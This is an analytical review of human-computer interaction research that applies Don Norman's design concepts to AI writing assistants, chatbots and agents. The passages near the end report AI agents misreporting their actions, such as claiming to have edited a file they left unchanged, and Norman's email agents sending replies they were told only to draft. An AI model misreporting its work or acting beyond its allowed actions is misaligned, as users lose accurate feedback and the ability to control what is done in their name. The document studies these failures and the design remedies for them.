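Some earlier experiments had tested whether designers can prepare people for an imperfect AI. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) compared two versions of an assistant that detected meeting requests in email. The versions were equally accurate, but one tended to avoid false alarms and the other tended to avoid missing real requests. People's impressions of accuracy and their willingness to accept the assistant differed greatly between the two.

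Kocielnik and colleagues also tested three ways of setting expectations: an indicator of the assistant's accuracy, an explanation with examples, and a control for adjusting its behavior. These techniques significantly increased acceptance. This supports Norman's 1994 advice to give people accurate expectations of an agent, and it is more direct evidence for G2 than Li's failed experiment. But greater acceptance is only good if the assistant is worth using, since an unreliable one could still waste people's time.

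Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied whether teaching people how a system works helps them. According to *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), participants who learned how a music recommender worked formed more accurate mental models and were more satisfied with its output. Music is an easy test case because a wrong recommendation is obvious to the listener and skipping it takes almost no effort.

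Work on AI that gives advice was less encouraging. In a 2021 paper on how explanations affect teams of people and AI, Gagan Bansal and colleagues argued that explanations should inform people instead of persuading them. Rismani and colleagues cite the paper among studies in which persuasive explanations led people to rely on AI too much or trust it too little. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations can accompany poor joint performance. The argument against persuasive explanations is a problem for any simple reading of G11, since Li's participants trusted the product more because of an explanation they had not read.

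### An experiment with a writing assistant

Rismani and colleagues tested whether understanding an AI system helps people catch its mistakes. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools and asked each to write a cover letter for a customer service job in 15 minutes, with five more if needed. When participants pressed the Tab key, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model suggested up to five ways to continue. The researchers added one spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions.

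Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, while the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. Rismani and colleagues call the resulting beliefs functional and structural mental models. They cite a 1987 chapter by Norman for the view that mental models are partial, changing and sometimes wrong, so the experiment both tests one of the concepts and has a documented link to Norman.

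People who saw the longer video did better on questions about the assistant's inner workings. Rismani and colleagues expected them to steer the assistant more and write better letters, but their finished letters had more errors per word, according to the writing checker Grammarly, a moderate difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters.

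The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how often they gave the assistant instructions. Human raters found the letters equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone. People who had seen the longer video found the assistant easier to use, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The researchers tentatively suggest that people overtrusted the system because learning how it worked made it seem more competent. More specifically, the longer video correctly told people that the assistant filtered its suggestions before displaying them, and some viewers may have thought this meant the system had already checked them. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content but did not check grammar. The experiment did not test this possibility.

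The result is evidence against the assumption that knowing more about a system leads to better oversight. It is consistent with Norman's view, since he cared whether a mental model was useful rather than complete. For this task, "about two in five suggestions contain a mistake, so read each one" would have been a better model than an explanation of how the text was generated. The researchers' outline of the two videos does not include such a warning.

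This may also explain why the result differs from some findings about machines. Rismani and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who understood how adaptive cruise control operates were better at overriding it than drivers who knew only the controls. Drivers can use that understanding to judge when cruise control is likely to fail, but writers can't tell which suggestion has a misspelled word from knowing how a language model continues a sentence.

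The experiment was small, and a larger one could easily find a smaller effect or none. In a pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the shorter-video group and 11% of those accepted by the longer-video group. In the main experiment, two-thirds of the shorter-video group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that native language affected which faulty suggestions people accepted, but the finished letters could also contain people's own mistakes. The analysis of accepted suggestions was also exploratory.

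The experiment is also limited by its use of spelling and grammar mistakes, which Rismani and colleagues chose because people would agree on what was wrong and could easily fix it. The results may not apply to false statements about the applicant's experience, or to an agent that sends the letter before the user can edit it.

The interviews are more useful for judging Norman's and Shneiderman's advice about control. People in both groups said they felt in control because they could decide when to ask for suggestions, reject them and edit the text. Their understanding of the system seemed to matter much less. This agrees with Li's results for invocation, dismissal and correction. But most participants had noticed the assistant's mistakes, and some apparently still left faulty suggestions in their letters. So a high rating for feeling in control, which accounts for many of the largest effects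 in Li's experiments, does not show that a person is checking the AI's work.

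## Arguments that Norman's concepts fit learned systems poorly

The longer video in the writing-assistant experiment may have taught people the wrong things. A more basic possibility is that Norman's concepts depend on the designer knowing what the system will do, and that nobody fully knows this about a learned system.

### Explaining a system that nobody can fully predict

In Norman's account, a designer starts with a conceptual model and builds a system image that conveys it. This is possible for an ordinary thermostat because its makers know exactly what it will do. Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, traced designers' particular difficulty with AI to two sources. One is capability uncertainty, meaning doubt about what a system can do and how well. The other is output complexity, which grows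 with the number and variety of outputs the system might produce.

Yang and colleagues sorted AI systems into four levels. A Level 1 system, such as a face detector, learns from a fixed set of data, has only a few possible outputs, and poses no special difficulty for designers. A Level 4 system, such as a search engine, a recommender system or automated email replies, keeps learning after release and produces open-ended outputs. Designers find it hard to anticipate when such a system will fail, and its performance changes as people use it. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), treats a tool for life-and-death treatment decisions as Level 1, so the levels measure design difficulty, not potential harm.

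Yang and colleagues were studying designers' methods, but their findings pose a serious problem for Norman's conceptual model. A designer who can't say when a system will fail can't build a system image that shows users when it will fail. A Level 4 system can also change after a user has learned how it behaves, the inconsistency that Amershi and colleagues described in autocomplete and search.

The best reply is that Norman asked for a conceptual model to be useful, not complete. For example, the description "It writes fluent drafts but sometimes invents facts, so check every name and number" leaves out nearly everything about how a language model works, but people can still act on it.

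Whether that is enough depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose an assistant summarizes 100 emails and gets five wrong. If all five errors are among the 20 emails with attachments, a user who knows this can catch every error by checking those 20. If the errors are spread randomly, checking 20 emails catches one error on average. To be sure of catching all five, the user has to read all 100, which is the work the assistant was meant to save.

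An error rate therefore helps people decide whether to use a system, but not which outputs to check. Norman wanted mental models to do more. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) quotes his view that they give users "predictive and explanatory powers". So the reply succeeds when errors are regular, or when checking takes little effort, as it does for a music recommendation. It fails when errors are irregular and checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the task.

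In that case, a better explanation may be the wrong remedy. Essence of Software's *conceptual models* makes a similar complaint about one of Norman's examples, a refrigerator whose two controls interact. Making the fresh food colder diverts cold air from the freezer, so the ice cream thaws. Norman blamed the controls for suggesting a false conceptual model. His critic argues that the refrigerator lacks suitable controls, so presumably even an owner who understood the mechanism would have trouble with it. Similarly, people dealing with irregular errors may need a more reliable AI system, or one that can do less damage, more than they need a better explanation of it.

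### The empty text box

A chatbot's text box is a signifier because it shows people where to type, but it gives almost no sign of which requests will succeed. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes users' difficulties to a lack of "affordances", which it defines as interface elements meant to communicate what a system can do. It cites *The Design of Everyday Things* for the term, but Norman would call these elements signifiers. The criticism of chatbots is fair, and Norman's concepts state it precisely, since in his vocabulary a chatbot has many affordances and very few signifiers.

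Showing users a few sample requests does not solve the problem. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) discusses a sample request displayed by Microsoft's assistant Cortana, "What's on my calendar tomorrow?" A user could not tell from this that Cortana was unable to answer the same question about their boss's calendar.

Subramonyam and colleagues think language models add a third gulf to Norman's two. They call it the gulf of envisioning, the distance between a user's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates how the model could produce a good result. Their example is a person who types "Write a toast for Taylor".

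The gulf of execution is narrow here, because the system accepts ordinary English and there are no menus to search. The gulf of evaluation also looks narrow, because anyone can read the toast on the screen. But the toast will probably be generic, because the prompt left out that Taylor is the user's best friend, is retiring and plays golf. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest a fuller prompt for a heartwarming retirement-party toast of about five minutes, with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course.

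To write the fuller prompt, the user has to foresee three things:

- **What the model can do with the request (the capability gap).** The user has to turn a vague goal into a task the model can carry out, which includes working out what it needs to know about Taylor.
- **How to instruct it (the instruction gap).** Asking for "funny" or "heartfelt", or telling the model to write as the host of the event, changes the speech, and even slight changes of wording can have large effects.
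- **What a good toast would look like (the intentionality gap).** People who write their own toast work this out as they go. Someone who starts by judging a finished draft may have no standard to judge it by and cannot tell whether the model could do better. They may also become attached to the first draft and only polish it.

Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish the last gap from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which comes from unclear feedback that a designer can improve. Here the toast is clear, but the user has not decided what they wanted from it.

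How much of this is new is debatable. Liu and colleagues treat many problems with natural-language interfaces as variations or consequences of Norman's gulf of execution. The capability and instruction gaps seem to fit there, since they concern what the system can do and how to get it to do it. Norman's model of action also already had a stage for forming an intention, which the 2013 version calls planning. Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge this stage and say most researchers took it for granted. The case for a separate problem is strongest for the intentionality gap, although people who hire a speechwriter face it too. A good speechwriter would ask about Taylor before starting, and Subramonyam and colleagues recommend tools that likewise ask for missing details.

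Their framework is theoretical. They apply it to ChatGPT and two other products and look for design patterns in 12 systems, but they do not test whether narrowing the gaps improves results.

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment on a spreadsheet tool. A user types a request such as "Create a new column with the year", and a language model turns it into code. The tool runs the code and translates it back into an English command that the user can edit and resubmit. In Norman's terms, the translation is feedback about the last request and a signifier for the next one. The researchers compared this tool with one that gave general advice on phrasing requests. In a study of 24 people, users of the translations better understood what the system could do and what language it needed, and they recovered better from failures.

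This is a good answer to the empty text box for some tasks. It works for code because code, unlike a toast, has an exact meaning that the tool can put back into English.

### Steering and checking the AI's work

Users of ordinary software choose an operation, such as deleting a word, whereas users of AI often describe an outcome and leave the system to work out how to produce it. Terry and colleagues divide this kind of interaction into three forms of alignment, meaning agreement between a user and an AI about a task. Each form implies a gulf, and they map all three onto Norman's gulfs. Their running example is a request to a coding assistant for a to-do list app.

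| Form of alignment | What the user needs to settle | In the to-do app | Norman's closest gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the AI should produce | The assistant describes a JavaScript app that can add and delete items | Execution |
| Process | How the AI should produce it | The assistant lists the code libraries and style it will use | Mainly execution, but also evaluation |
| Evaluation | Whether the result is right | The user runs the app in an isolated test environment | Evaluation |

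The process gulf is the real addition to Norman's two gulfs. It arises because a person and an AI would do the same task differently. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Painters don't work this way, so a user who wants to step in halfway has no familiar stage to change. The research tool PromptPaint gives users some control by letting them switch prompts partway through. Terry and colleagues also cite Liu's spreadsheet tool, which uses editable English as a simplified stand-in for the code. The process gulf spans both of Norman's gulfs because people may want to steer the process beforehand and inspect it afterward, as a teacher checks the working in a math problem.

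Long before Terry and colleagues, Norman criticized silent autopilots and, in 1994, demanded traceable agents. Both points concerned how a machine reaches its result, but he made neither part of his two gulfs. Terry and colleagues address that omission.

Terry and colleagues also argue that the gulfs they describe may be impossible to bridge completely for sufficiently advanced AI, whereas Norman meant designers to be able to bridge his. A very general system may have abilities that nobody can list, its internal workings may stay obscure, and its output may be beyond the user's expertise. This argument is persuasive about full understanding, but people often need less. As Terry and colleagues note, verifying a result is easier than understanding it. Without reading an app's code, a person can confirm that it adds and deletes items, though this check would not reveal a hidden security flaw.

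Checking the process also requires an accurate record of it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in Reddit posts. In 10.3% of them, the agent had misreported its actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after claiming to have changed it. An agent's summary is therefore poor feedback unless something else confirms it. The paper recommends evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or replays.

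They also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. The kinds of failure that participants rated most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. This fits Norman's worry about automation that gives too little feedback.

### Whether researchers are replacing the model

Two papers from 2026 extend Norman's model instead of replacing it. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call his gulfs foundational and say they persist in everything from door handles to the newest technology. They add the gulf of envisioning as a new challenge. They think the two problems that Yang and colleagues identified remain even though models have improved. They also cite research showing that chat interfaces can hide the randomness of a model's answers, which makes it hard for people to know how far to trust those answers.

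Ziems and colleagues describe efforts to narrow the gulf of envisioning by giving models more information about their users. Such a model might already have information about Taylor's golf, but it would be less help to a user who has not thought about what the toast should be like.

In *Texterial*, Shen, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) redraw Norman's stages of action and mark where language models make them harder. In response, they propose an interface that treats text as a physical material. In one prototype, users pinch a passage to make it more concrete, smudge it to make it more abstract and stretch it to add detail. Shen and colleagues rate the gulf of envisioning as high for a chat interface and very low for their approach, and the gulfs of execution and evaluation as moderate for chat and low for their approach.

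These ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on earlier theory rather than measurement. The project's studies were also small, with four people in the first and ten in the focus groups that tried the prototypes. Two of the first four said treating text as material could make it hard to express what they wanted while keeping control, which fits poorly with a low gulf of execution. Users may discover a pinch gesture more easily than a good prompt, but they still can't foresee the words it will produce.

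The two papers can't represent the whole field, and they are not independent evidence for a third gulf because both rely on Subramonyam and colleagues. But they show that some researchers still start from Norman's model even though they think it is incomplete.

### Norman's 2026 essay

Norman's own proposal sounds more radical. In his July 2026 essay *Beyond Human Categories*, he argues that generative AI is a new kind of entity, a specialist in nearly everything and therefore also a generalist, and that people should stop judging it by standards meant for humans and animals. The abstract calls for "entirely new frameworks". Norman discloses that Google's Gemini model wrote much of the abstract and that he refined it. In the body of the essay, he asks a little more mildly for new categories and new ways to describe these systems.

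Norman wants to drop the categories of consciousness, intelligence, empathy and morality. He points out that scientists can't explain these satisfactorily even in people. The essay does not discuss signifiers, constraints or the gulfs of execution and evaluation, so it is not evidence that he has given up on them.

In their place, Norman recommends thinking of AI as one node in a system of distributed cognition, in which thinking is spread across people and tools. He credits the idea to Edwin Hutchins, his co-author on the direct manipulation chapter, and published on it with Jiajie Zhang in 1994. The idea widens the analysis from one user at one screen to everyone and everything involved in a task, but the essay gives designers little to apply. Its practical advice is to check every source, including AI.

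Norman himself sometimes describes AI in human terms. He says that it is "trying so hard to please" and that he "murdered" a set of agents he had built to handle his email. He had instructed them to sort and summarize his messages and to draft replies but not send them. They sent the replies anyway, including some that committed him to things he did not want to do. He found out when puzzled friends told him that the messages did not sound like him, and he shut the agents down.

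Norman's design concepts fit the episode well, though he does not use them to analyze it. The instruction "Do not send" works only if the agents interpret it correctly and follow it every time. A constraint, such as permission to save drafts but not to send them, would have made sending impossible, and the worst failure would have been bad drafts. There was also too little feedback, since Norman learned about the emails from the recipients. The undo he had asked for in 1994 would have come too late. Terry and colleagues likewise advise letting users check an AI's interpretation of a request before it takes actions that can't be undone.

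Norman's friends caught the error because they knew how he wrote. A stranger would probably have thought the replies were real. In terms of distributed cognition, part of the checking happened outside the interface.

Constraints can make an agent less useful. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that requiring confirmation for every action can wipe out the benefit of delegating. Here, little of that benefit would have been lost, because Norman intended to decide what to send anyway. An agent meant to answer routine mail on its own would need permission to send, perhaps only to certain addresses.

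One anecdote can show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often or why. Norman does not name the product, quote his instructions or describe the agents' permissions. The model may have failed to follow a clear instruction, or the software may have sent drafts automatically because it was set up incorrectly. Withholding permission to send would have prevented the damage in either case.

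Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common category of failure that Mittal and colleagues collected from Reddit, accounting for 13.0% of the total. This figure is a share of complaints and does not measure how often agents ignore instructions. The wider group of failures to follow instructions or plans fell from about 31% of reports in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions while people gave them larger tasks, which led to other complaints.

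To prevent a failure from recurring, the survey participants who had experienced one most often proposed changing their instructions (36% of their longer-term remedies). They were more inclined to change an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions than those who had experienced one. Mittal and colleagues see the experienced users as more pragmatic. Rewording a prompt is easy, but by Norman's reasoning it leaves the agent able to repeat the failure.
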